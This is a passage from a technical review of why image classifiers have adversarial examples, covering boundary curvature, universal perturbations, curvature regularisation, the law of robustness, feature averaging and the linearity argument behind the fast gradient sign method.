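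Curvature and sensitivity therefore overlap only partly. The component of a typical adversarial change along the shared curved directions had 64% of the change's length, or about 41% of its squared length. Squared lengths add up over perpendicular directions, so the other 59% of the squared length lay outside the shared curved directions.

### One change that fools a network on most images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues constructed single changes that each fool a network on most natural images. Their method combines the small changes that push individual images across the boundary into one change of limited length. This combined change also works on new images and, to a considerable extent, on other networks. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), such changes fooled leading ImageNet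 classifiers on about 80% or more of images, and their length was at most 4% of the image's.

Universal perturbations are much longer than the shortest change that works for a single image. If an image has 150,528 values of around 0.5, a limit of 4% of its l2 length allows a perturbation of length about 7.8, which is roughly five steps out of 255 for every value. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) notes that people can often faintly see a distortion of this size.

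For a single small change to make a network misclassify many different photographs, the boundaries near those photographs must share either the directions they face or the directions in which they bend. If the boundaries faced in unrelated directions, a change made for one photograph would act on the others like random noise, and would need to be hundreds of times as long as the distance from a photograph to the nearest boundary.

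Shared positive curvature would be enough. Suppose that the boundary near an image follows a circle of curvature κ in some direction. A step in that direction starts out parallel to the boundary, but the boundary bends into its path, and the step crosses it after a distance of

√(2r/κ − r²).

With a boundary distance of r = 0.2 and a curvature of κ = 1, a step of length 0.6 in the curved direction reaches the boundary. This is three times the boundary distance, and a step in the opposite direction works equally well. A typical random step in the CIFAR-10 cube would have to be about 11 long to cross a flat boundary at the same distance. If the boundaries near many images curve this way in the same direction, one step in that direction fools the network on all of them.

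Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, tested this explanation by measuring how class scores changed along curved directions. For each class, they moved images from other classes to the boundary with that class, averaged the second-derivative matrices of the score difference there, and took the most curved directions of the average. They then added growing amounts of a single direction to every image in the dataset. Along positively curved directions, more and more images entered the target class, whether the direction was added or subtracted. Along negatively curved directions, images left the class, and flat directions had little effect. In one example, adding mild diamond-shaped stripes to an image of a deer made the network classify it as a frog.

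The networks' accuracy also depended on the directions that produced these errors. The same link appeared in several architectures, and Jetley and colleagues concluded that suppressing a network's response to the vulnerable directions must reduce its accuracy. The visible patterns are simple textures with no clear connection to frogs or any other class, but they help to classify new test images. This is evidence against the idea that a network's vulnerable directions come merely from chance features of its training set.

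This conclusion applies to networks that have already learned to use these directions. Different training can change which directions a network uses, so the accuracy lost by making a network robust is not fixed. For example, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench is almost as accurate on unaltered images as the standard network.

### Successive perpendicular directions

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined the boundary around individual images in their preprint *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, they searched for the shortest change that made the network misclassify it. They then looked for the shortest successful change perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and continued until they had 50 directions per image. They did this for standard and adversarially trained versions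 of a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70-16.

The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, most steeply at the start. The table gives the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks when the changes follow only the first or only the tenth direction. Accuracy is scaled so that a change of zero length gives each network's clean accuracy (95.25% and 90.83%).

| l2 length of the change | Standard, first direction | Standard, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
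|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

A perturbation of length 0.5 along the tenth direction alone fooled the standard network on all 100 images. Changes to the standard network's inputs became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction, compared with around the twentieth for the adversarially trained network.

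The number of directions also shows that the boundaries cannot all be flat. With ten classes, an image has nine boundaries to other classes. If each were a single plane, every step of the search would use up at least one new perpendicular direction, and after nine steps every remaining direction would run parallel to all nine planes. Apart from small errors, the search could not find a tenth direction, let alone a fiftieth. Fawzi and colleagues' finding that boundaries are nearly flat in random subspaces is compatible with this, because a random subspace contains only a small part of any given curved direction.

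Paiton and colleagues also searched for the boundary along 100 random combinations of the 50 directions for each image. The boundary was usually about as close as it was along the 50 directions themselves, but sometimes it was much farther away. These results exclude combinations for which the boundary fell outside the permitted pixel range, up to 60% of the samples for the standard network.

They interpret the results as evidence for large, continuous adversarial regions rather than isolated pockets. However, fifty directions are only 1.6% of the 3,072 available, and most of the rest remain unexplored. The search also fixes each direction before looking for the next, so choosing the whole set together might find closer boundaries. The pattern was similar for both architectures and largely the same for MNIST networks with five different random starts, though the search found fewer than 30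 directions for most MNIST images.

The preprint also casts doubt on the earlier estimate by Tramèr and colleagues that adversarial examples span about 25 dimensions. Their method reset pixel values that fell outside the permitted range, which changes the angles between directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated this step on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions remained exactly perpendicular.

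### Where the boundary curves most

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with a smooth activation function and used 50 images with ten directions each. They compared boundary points between an image and its adversarial examples with boundary points between two test images. The average curvature was larger in magnitude near the adversarial examples, and in the standard network it tended to be negative, as in the 2018 study. The boundary was also more curved within the adversarial directions than within random ones.

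Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both places, but more so near the images. The training method had a much stronger effect than the architecture or the test accuracy. A check on WideResNet-70-16 gave similar results, but it covered only ten images and eight directions because it required so much computation.

Paiton and colleagues argue that several earlier studies used incorrect curvature formulas. They tested the formulas on spheres, whose principal curvatures all equal one divided by the radius. Their own formula, which treats the boundary locally as the graph of a function with one fewer variable than the input, was correct to within rounding error. On a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, the average error was about 150 for a formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis and 0.1 for one by Ben Poole and colleagues.

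The second error looks harmless. Poole's formula returns ten values for a surface that has nine principal curvatures. The extra value is a zero for the direction perpendicular to the sphere, and averaging its error of 1 over ten values gives exactly 0.1. The same rule explains the errors for the other spheres. The flaw in the thesis formula is more serious, because the formula does not divide the gradient by its length before removing the perpendicular direction. The 2018 study by Fawzi and colleagues prints the same formula, so its exact curvature values are uncertain if the computation followed it literally. The study's noise test and the class scores of Jetley and colleagues do not depend on those values, because both come from measuring directly how the networks respond to changes in the chosen directions.

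### Does curvature cause the vulnerability?

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images and flattens it, but this does not show whether the flattening causes the robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) addressed this question in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* by reducing curvature without training on adversarial examples. They reduced the curvature of the loss as a function of the image, not the curvature of the boundary itself.

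Their theorem approximates the loss near an image by a quadratic function. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise before the label changes, g the gradient of the loss, and ν the largest eigenvalue of its second-derivative matrix, which measures the strongest upward curvature. The boundary distance is then at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

If c and ‖g‖ are both 1, this minimum distance is 1 when the loss is linear, 0.5 when ν is 4, and 0.25 when ν is 24. A loss that curves upward rises faster as the step gets longer, so a shorter step is enough. The bound is exact when the gradient points in the most curved direction.

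To lower the curvature, they added a penalty to standard training:

‖∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)‖² / h².

The curvature penalty in CURE grows with the change in the loss gradient between the image x and a nearby point. That point is a short step h away from x, in a direction z in which the loss tends to curve strongly. The table compares CURE with standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, under a 20-step gradient attack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

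| Network and test images | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is a driving cause of robustness rather than a by-product of adversarial training. Their experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because they penalised curvature directly, and accuracy under attack rose from zero to around 40%. Adversarial training still did 4 to 7 percentage points better, so the experiment does not show that curvature accounts for its whole effect.

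A penalty on gradient changes can also affect more than the boundary's shape. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, but its loss is curved because the usual loss is a curved function of the scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant changes the curvature of the loss but leaves the boundary unchanged. The CURE results therefore support a causal role for the loss surface more directly than for the boundary's curvature.

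Curvature also affects how hard it is to find adversarial examples. In a related experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a standard ResNet-18 with perturbations of up to 4/255. A single full-size gradient step left 38.0% accuracy, and 20 smaller steps left 0.2%. After further training on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss surface is nearly linear, the first gradient points in almost the right direction, so extra steps gain little. The adversarially trained network is more robust, even though simple attacks come closer to finding its worst errors.

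The association between flatness and robustness is partly geometric. Moving the nearest boundary point from a distance of 0.1 to a distance of 1 lowers the maximum possible positive curvature there from 10 to 1. Any method that moves the boundary away therefore rules out the tightest enclosing curves, even if curvature played no part in making the network vulnerable.

A smoother loss surface does not always indicate a more robust network either. In the preprint *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with adversarial budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. At the first step of an attack, the average similarity between successive gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Yet the second network had the higher robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 (68.24% against 8.35%). This comparison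 is weakened because Durgule recorded the gradients during attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies were similar (72.98% and 75.26%). It still shows that networks that are nearly equally robust at a given budget can have very different gradient behaviour.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives an upper limit on a network's curvature from limits on its layers, and uses it to calculate a radius around each correctly classified image that contains no adversarial examples. The radius also depends on the scores and their gradients, so low curvature alone does not guarantee that the boundary is far away. In the quadratic approximation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a loss with no curvature puts the boundary at a distance of c/‖g‖, which is tiny if the gradient g is large. The overlapping balls of Sutton and colleagues have a perfectly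 flat boundary with adversarial examples beside almost every point. A boundary can therefore be close without being curved, although strong curvature can bring it closer.

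## Whether the learned function is too complex or too simple

Some researchers blame adversarial examples on a function that is too complex for its data, which is how many people picture overfitting. However, adversarial examples do not require a strongly curved boundary. Other researchers blame a function that is too simple to keep the classes well apart. The two sides often mean different things by complexity.

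### Four measures of complexity

The easiest measure of the learned function's complexity is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A WideResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million of them, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

A function's Lipschitz constant measures its steepness as the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. Suppose a function g is positive for one class and negative for the other, and has Lipschitz constant L. Changing an image x by a distance r changes g by at most L·r, so x is at least |g(x)|/L away from the decision boundary, where g is zero.

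A third measure is the number of bends. Most image networks are piecewise linear, so one can count the linear pieces or the planes along which the slope changes. A fourth measure is the simplicity of the rule the network has learned. A network that recognises frogs by one texture has a simpler rule than one that also uses legs and eyes, but there is no agreed way to quantify this.

A function can be complex by one measure and simple by another. Multiplying all scores by ten also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by ten, but leaves every label and the boundary unchanged. For this reason, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, consider the Lipschitz constant of the scores alone uninformative about a classifier. The number of parameters can also differ from the number of bends. A convolutional layer with 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has only 1,792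 parameters, but it is applied at all 1,024 positions of a CIFAR-10 image and can produce bends along 65,536 different planes. Conversely, hidden units that cancel each other out add parameters without adding bends.

### The case that networks are too complex

Szegedy and colleagues attributed both the success of deep networks and their strange behaviour to their expressiveness, the ability to represent a very wide range of functions. To see how strongly AlexNet could respond to a small change, they calculated an upper bound for the Lipschitz constant of each layer. This bound is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can lengthen any input. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. Their product is about 790,000, so the network could enlarge a change by at most that factor, leaving aside its normalisation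 steps.

That product is weak evidence of excess complexity. A change grows by the full factor only if each layer turns it into the direction the next layer amplifies most. Szegedy and colleagues warned that large bounds do not imply adversarial examples, although small enough bounds rule them out. The product also depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect the labels.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also reports MNIST experiments on linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers. One of these has 7,850 parameters, compared with about 90,000 for a small network with two hidden layers. An average change of 0.062 per pixel was enough to make the linear classifier get every training image wrong, about the same as for the network. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised the required change to 0.14, but also raised the linear classifier's test error from 7.4%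 to 20%. A classifier can therefore have adversarial examples without having many parameters or a complicated boundary.

Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether networks with more complex boundaries do worse on new images. They drew a straight line between two training images from different classes and found the point where the network's answer changed. They called such points adversarial examples, but most are visible blends of a cat and a dog and not small changes to either. To describe one part of the boundary, they connected an image to a group of similar images from the other class and collected the crossing points. If the crossing points vary along principal axes with variances λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>n</sub>, and q<sub>i</sub> is the share of the total variance along axis i, the complexity score is

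−(Σ q<sub>i</sub> log q<sub>i</sub>) / log n.

The score is 0 if all the points lie on one line and 1 if they spread equally in every direction.

They divided 1,440 photographs of cats and 1,440 of dogs into training and test sets, and trained three networks until each had over 95% training accuracy. The networks' test accuracies were 73.0%, 62.6% and 58.3%, and their average scores were 0.850, 0.877 and 0.887. The scores ranked the networks in the same order for groups of 3 to 30 neighbouring images. This fits the idea that overfitted networks have more complex boundaries, but there were only three networks, and they also differed in design. The most accurate on the test set had three convolutional layers, and the least accurate had none.

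The score is also a doubtful measure of how much a boundary bends. Points spread evenly over a flat boundary in 30 dimensions vary in 29 directions, which gives a high score of log 29/log 30, or 0.99. Conversely, Guan and Loew acknowledge that a lumpy boundary can score low if the crossing points line up. They also did not measure how small a change to an input would alter each network's answer, so their results concern generalisation and not adversarial examples.

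Yao (2022), in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, concluded that well-trained networks do not have complex boundaries. He plotted the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10 using the values in VGG19's last hidden layer. The plotted boundary looked ragged shortly before training accuracy reached 100%, but it was almost straight in the final network.

The conclusion holds only for the space of last-layer values. The scores are linear functions of those values, so the boundary between cat and dog in that space is exactly flat at every stage of training. The ragged shapes must come from reducing hundreds of dimensions to two for the plot. The change during training shows that the network moved the two classes apart in its last layer. A flat boundary in that layer can still correspond to a strongly curved one in pixel space.

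### The case that networks are too simple

Alhussein Fawzi, Omar Fawzi and Pascal Frossard argued in 2015 that classifiers are vulnerable because they are not flexible enough for their task. They proved, for instance, that the distance between the average images of two classes limits how robust an accurate linear classifier can be. The limit applies even if individual images from the two classes are much further apart.

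A boundary can classify every point correctly and still be too simple to withstand perturbations, as an example with three points in a plane shows. Let (−3, 0) and (3, 0) belong to class A, and (0, 1) to class B. The straight line y = 0.5 separates the classes but is only 0.5 from each point, and no other straight line does better. Suppose an attacker can move each point by up to 1. The discs of radius 1 around the class A points do not overlap the disc around the class B point, because their centers are 3.16 apart. But every straight line that separates the points cuts into at least one disc, so only a bent boundary can separate the discs by class. The V-shaped boundary y = 3|x| − 4 does this and is 1.58 from each point.

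The table compares two functions with these boundaries. Both equal 1 at the point of class B and −1 at the points of class A.

| | Straight boundary | Bent boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 2y − 1 | the smaller of (y − 3x + 4)/5 and (y + 3x + 4)/5 |
| Parameters | 3 | 6 |
| Bends in the boundary | 0 | 1 |
| Lipschitz constant | 2 | 0.63 |
| Distance from each point to the boundary | 0.5 | 1.58 |

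The more robust function has more parameters and more bends, but it is less steep. It also uses both coordinates, while the other function uses only the height.

This is consistent with the finding that adversarial training flattens the boundary near images. The corner of the V is 5 away from all three points, and the boundary is straight where it is nearest to them, so measuring curvature there would not detect the bend that makes the classifier robust.

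In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Preetum Nakkiran (2019) constructed tasks in which a simple classifier can be accurate, even on inputs with random noise, but every simple classifier is vulnerable to attack. Robust classifiers exist for these tasks, but they are more complex, and in some of the tasks exponentially more complex. His examples prove that such tasks are possible, but they don't show that recognising photographs is one of them.

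Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2017) used adversarial training on MNIST networks of different sizes. According to Bubeck and Sellke's summary of the results in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits, to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke add that other experiments have consistently found that increasing network size improves robustness more than it improves ordinary accuracy.

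Size also matters without adversarial training. Von Berg and colleagues trained networks of different widths on unaltered images until each had at least 99% training accuracy. They then enlarged an adversarial change to each image until the predicted label flipped, and averaged the sizes of the changes needed. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) calls the average boundary distance over all data "global robustness". On CIFAR-10, the measured average grew with width in both convolutional and fully connected networks, though in the fully connected ones it levelled off along with test accuracy. If surplus parameters brought the boundary close to the images, the wider networks should have done worse. Width alone does not make a network robust, however, since a standard WideResNet-28-10 has no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation size.

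A network may need to be larger to be robust on new images than on its training images alone. Binghui Li, Jikai Jin and colleagues (2022) proved that a moderately large network can be robust on every training image if the classes are well separated. But for some data, robustness on new images requires a network whose size grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, even when a linear classifier is accurate on unaltered images. If the data lie on a surface with few dimensions, a network whose size grows exponentially with that smaller number is enough. Like Nakkiran's examples, the lower bound concerns the hardest data and may not apply to photographs.

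### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved a general relation between two of these measures, parameters and steepness. Suppose a network with p parameters learns from n examples in d dimensions, and the labels contain noise, so that even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of σ². If the network's average squared error on the training examples is lower than σ² by some margin m, it has fitted part of the noise. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of the order

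(m/σ) · √(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. A network with about as many parameters as training examples can fit the noise, but only with a function whose Lipschitz constant is of order √d. To fit it with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with the dimension, the network needs about nd parameters.

The proof relies on a property called isoperimetry. Data have this property if every function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average on nearly all of the data:

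P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / (2cL²) ),

for some constant c. Such a function can hardly equal 1 on one half of the data and −1 on the other. If the labels are random, the chance that it fits all n of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²). The chance that any of N such functions fits is at most N times as large, or exp(log N − nd/L²). A network with p parameters of limited size behaves roughly like a collection of functions with log N ≈ p. If L is far below √(nd/p), almost certainly none of them fits.

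For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the square root is √(50,000 × 3,072 / 36,500,000), or about 2. This figure omits the theorem's constants and the factor m/σ, so it gives only an order of magnitude. The scale of the data also matters. In one standard case of the theorem, the data lie in a cube with a diameter of 1, where any function that equals 1 on one image and −1 on another has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2 anyway. If a network had a Lipschitz constant of exactly 2 and scored every image 1 or −1, its boundary would be at least half the cube's diameter from every image. In the usual pixel units, that distance is about 28, or about 16 times the longest change that the 8/255 budget allows.

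The proven bound is weaker still. The preprint *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) works out the constants but does not optimize them. With c = 1, the bound is at most 0.002 for this network, which rules nothing out. The law therefore does not explain why standard CIFAR-10 networks have adversarial examples.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their result with experiments by replacing the number of pixels with a smaller effective dimension, a comparison they call highly speculative. For MNIST they assume 15 to 150 dimensions, which puts nd between 1 and 10 million. This range roughly overlaps with the sizes at which Madry's networks became robust. For ImageNet they estimate that good robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, and suggest that such networks may not exist yet because nobody has trained a large enough one. Wang's 2024 network reached 71.0%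 robust accuracy with one billion parameters, so a good deal of robustness is possible below that estimate. If CIFAR-10 has an effective dimension of about 20, nd is only one million, and a WideResNet-28-10 has 36 times that many parameters.

Several of the assumptions are hard to check for photographs. An image's overall brightness is a smooth function of its pixels but varies greatly between photographs, so isoperimetry can hold only with a large constant c or an effective dimension well below the number of pixels. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) removed the isoperimetry assumption. According to Peter, its bound for arbitrary data of limited extent is of order √(n/p), without the factor d. For the CIFAR-10 network, √(n/p) is about 0.04.

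The law also assumes that the weights have limited size. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights for which the law fails. Shmalo's 2026 preprint, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves a version for networks with one hidden layer that holds for weights of any size. This version replaces the number of parameters with the number k of distinct planes along which the function bends, and gives a lower bound on steepness of order √(n/(k + 1)), again ignoring a logarithmic factor. A less steep fit therefore requires more bends, as with the three points in the plane, and extra hidden units that create no new bends do not lower the bound.

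Having enough parameters does not guarantee a robust network. Bubeck and Sellke show this indirectly with the function that proves their bound nearly tight. They place a smooth bump at every training point, with the height given by that point's label:

f(x) = Σ g(‖x − x<sub>i</sub>‖) · y<sub>i</sub>.

Here g falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. If the training points are at least 1 apart, the function fits every label, right or wrong, with a low Lipschitz constant and about nd parameters. But it has only memorised its training data, because a new random point almost always lies outside all the bumps, where the function is zero. Peter also cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on networks in which training adjusts only the last layer and the earlier weights stay random. In their setting, these networks are non-robust at any size.

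Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness concerns the function's largest slope anywhere, so it does not show that the steep parts lie near photographs. They note that the average squared slope of a function that fits the data can be exponentially small. The law does not apply if the labels contain no noise, or if training stops before the network fits the noise.

Von Berg and colleagues fix one of these weaknesses by restating the law in terms of the average boundary distance, which does not change when the scores are rescaled. If a classifier fits its training data better than any classifier of its kind can fit new data, its average boundary distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)), provided that d is large and p is at least n. This version applies directly to a finite set of classifiers. For networks with continuously adjustable weights, they prove a similar limit on the average score margin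 divided by the Lipschitz constant. This ratio can be much smaller than the actual distance.

### What gradient descent chooses

If a standard network has enough parameters to be robust, training must be producing a non-robust function when a robust one is possible. Gal Vardi and colleagues (2022) and Spencer Frei and colleagues (2023) proved that this happens in networks with one hidden layer, on artificial data of nearly perpendicular points or clusters. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, eventually leads these networks to a function that is accurate but vulnerable to small changes to its input, although a network of the same kind could be both accurate and robust. Hancheng Min and René Vidal conjectured in 2024 that each hidden unit ends up responding to an average of the clusters.

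Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the conjecture for a similar setting. Their data form k clusters, whose centres μ<sub>1</sub>, …, μ<sub>k</sub> are perpendicular to one another and have length √d. Some clusters belong to one class and the rest to the other. The network has enough hidden units to give each cluster its own. After training from very small initial weights, however, every unit for the positive class has nearly the same weights, proportional to the sum of all the positive centres, and the negative units do the same with the negative centres. The result is close to

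f(x) = ReLU(s<sub>+</sub> · x) − ReLU(s<sub>−</sub> · x),

where s<sub>+</sub> and s<sub>−</sub> are the two sums, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

This function labels nearly all new data correctly. At the centre of a positive cluster, the first term is d and the second is zero. An attacker can flip the label by subtracting a little of every positive centre and adding a little of every negative one. If each class has half of the clusters, this takes a change of length √(d/k). With d = 3,072 and k = 10, this length is 17.5, while the point halfway to the nearest centre of the other class is 39.2 away. A network with a separate unit for each cluster can withstand changes of order √d, which is larger by a factor of order √k.

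The trained network has enough parameters to recognise each cluster separately, but it has learned a rule that is too simple and uses two sums instead. Its boundary is flat where the robust one has many corners. Overfitting is not the cause, because the network has near-perfect accuracy on new data and its weights reflect the true cluster centres.

Li and colleagues also proved that more detailed labels can correct this. If the network is trained to predict the cluster rather than only the class, gradient descent learns separate units for each cluster, and the resulting two-class classifier is as robust as possible up to a constant factor. The labels alone do not guarantee this robustness, because other networks also identify every cluster correctly but remain vulnerable. It also depends on which of these networks gradient descent finds.

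They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. A ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes identified the group of an attacked image more reliably than one trained only on the two groups. To look for averaging directly, they took a network that already recognised the ten classes and retrained only its last two layers, using either two labels or ten. With two labels, the new weights pointed about equally towards the average features of all five classes in a group, whereas with ten labels they pointed mostly towards the average features of a single class.

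The proofs rest on strong assumptions, including a dimension of at least order k<sup>10</sup> for k clusters, which is about ten billion for ten clusters. A simulation with 3,072 dimensions still showed the same averaging. The outcome may also depend on the network's design. Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient descent finds a robust network on similar clusters if the hidden units use a power of the ReLU function instead of ReLU. They supported this with experiments and an analysis of the early part of training, but not a full proof. A preference for simplicity does not always reduce robustness. Von Berg and colleagues cite work from 2025 which found that gradient descent favours functions with few connected decision regions, and they treat a low number of regions as a sign of a larger distance to the boundary.

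Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already learn from all ten labels and are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. If feature averaging is the reason, they must also be combining different features within each class. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks do this in more complicated ways, merging many fairly robust local features into one that predicts the class well but is easy to disturb.

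## The argument from linearity

Feature averaging makes a network vulnerable because the network adds up features it could have kept separate. In an older explanation, the addition itself is the cause. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear, not because they are too non-linear.

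The argument from linearity starts from the limited precision of digital images, which discard any difference smaller than one step in a colour value. If a change is smaller than one step at every pixel, a sensible classifier should give the same answer with or without it, at least when the classes are well separated.

A linear classifier does not have to behave this way. It multiplies each value of the image by a weight and adds up the results, so a change η to the image x changes the score by w · η, where w is the list of weights. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every value by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then changes by

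ε(|w<sub>1</sub>| + … + |w<sub>n</sub>|) = εmn,

where n is the number of values and m the average size of a weight. The change to any single value never exceeds ε, however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with n.

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.03, or just under eight steps out of 255. Each change contributes 0.0003, but together the attacker's changes shift the score by about 0.92. If the signs of the changes are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is 0.0003 × √3,072, or about 0.017. For an image with a score 0.5 above the boundary, this random noise would almost never change the classification, but the attacker's changes easily could.

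The last premise is that deep networks behave almost linearly near the data. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train. ReLU units pass positive numbers on unchanged, and maxout units output the largest of several weighted sums. Even sigmoid units, which respond along an S-shaped curve, work mostly in the curve's nearly straight middle in a well-tuned network. If this premise is right, the input change that works best against a linear model should also work against a deep network.

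### The fast gradient sign method

Near a given image, the gradient of a deep network's loss plays the same role as the weights of a linear classifier. The fast gradient sign method therefore moves every value by the full ε in a single step, in the direction of its gradient entry's sign. If the loss is linear over the whole budget, no other change within it raises the loss more. The method is also exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, because the best direction is the same everywhere. With ε = 0.25, it raised such a classifier's error in telling threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%.

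Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on three other classifiers. The softmax classifier in the table is linear, with one score per digit.

| Classifier | Images | Budget ε | Error under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

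The MNIST budget lets each pixel change by up to 64 steps out of 255, which is easily visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it cannot be compared directly with the usual 8/255. In their ImageNet example, an invisible change of 0.007, equivalent to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store, changed GoogLeNet's classification.

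These error rates are evidence for the linear explanation because an attack that uses a single gradient would work poorly if the loss curved sharply within the perturbation budget. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one MNIST digit along the attack direction and plotted the ten class scores against ε. The scores formed visibly straight segments, and the network kept misclassifying the digit over a wide range of ε. The network was a maxout network, which is piecewise linear by construction, so only the length of the segments is informative.

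A one-step attack can succeed without linearity, as long as the loss keeps rising in the initial direction. It can also miss many adversarial examples that an attack with more steps would find, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed on a standard ResNet-18. The gradient at the original image is therefore a useful but far from exact guide to the loss nearby.

Training on noise separately tests the summation argument. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST images in which every pixel had been randomly moved up or down by 0.25. The networks still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples, and 90.4% when the training noise was drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25. Training on fast gradient sign examples lowered the error to 17.9%. This difference would be expected if the harm comes from many aligned changes, because random changes nearly cancel out along any fixed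 direction. The 17.9% was measured under a one-step attack, so it does not establish how robust the network was to stronger attacks.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly non-linear model that gives a class a high score only near a stored centre. It mislabelled 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but they count it as resistant because its average confidence in these errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered test digits. When they tried deeper models with enough quadratic units to resist the attack, the trained models had high error even on the training set. They concluded that models which are easy to train are also easy to perturb.

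Their experiment with pure noise images fits this conclusion less well. Linear models give extreme scores far from the training data, so they should confidently classify noise as digits. The softmax classifier gave some digit a probability above 50% on 59.8% of the noise images, and the RBF network did so on none. But the maxout network, which is less linear than the softmax classifier, did so on 98.35%.

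### Does a larger image make the problem worse?

The shift in the score, εmn, grows with n, which seems to imply that larger images are more vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score of the unaltered image may also grow with n. The attack succeeds only if the shift exceeds that score, so if both grow at the same rate, larger images are no more vulnerable than smaller ones.

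To test this, they enlarged MNIST threes and sevens from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation, added slight noise to both versions, and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, the perturbation needed an l2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, these lengths are 0.164 and 0.155. The change per pixel therefore stayed about the same, although the number of pixels rose 51-fold.

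Whether the objection applies depends on how well the weights align with the images. Suppose pixel values are measured relative to a reference image on the boundary, and a is the average product of a weight and its pixel value. The score is then a·n, the attack shifts it by ε·m·n, and the label flips when ε exceeds a/m. Interpolation adds pixels that repeat their neighbours, and the SVM's weights become equally smooth, so a/m stays the same and the objection holds. If the signs of the weights have almost no relation to the image, the products mostly cancel and the score grows only as √n, so the ε needed to flip the label shrinks as the image grows.

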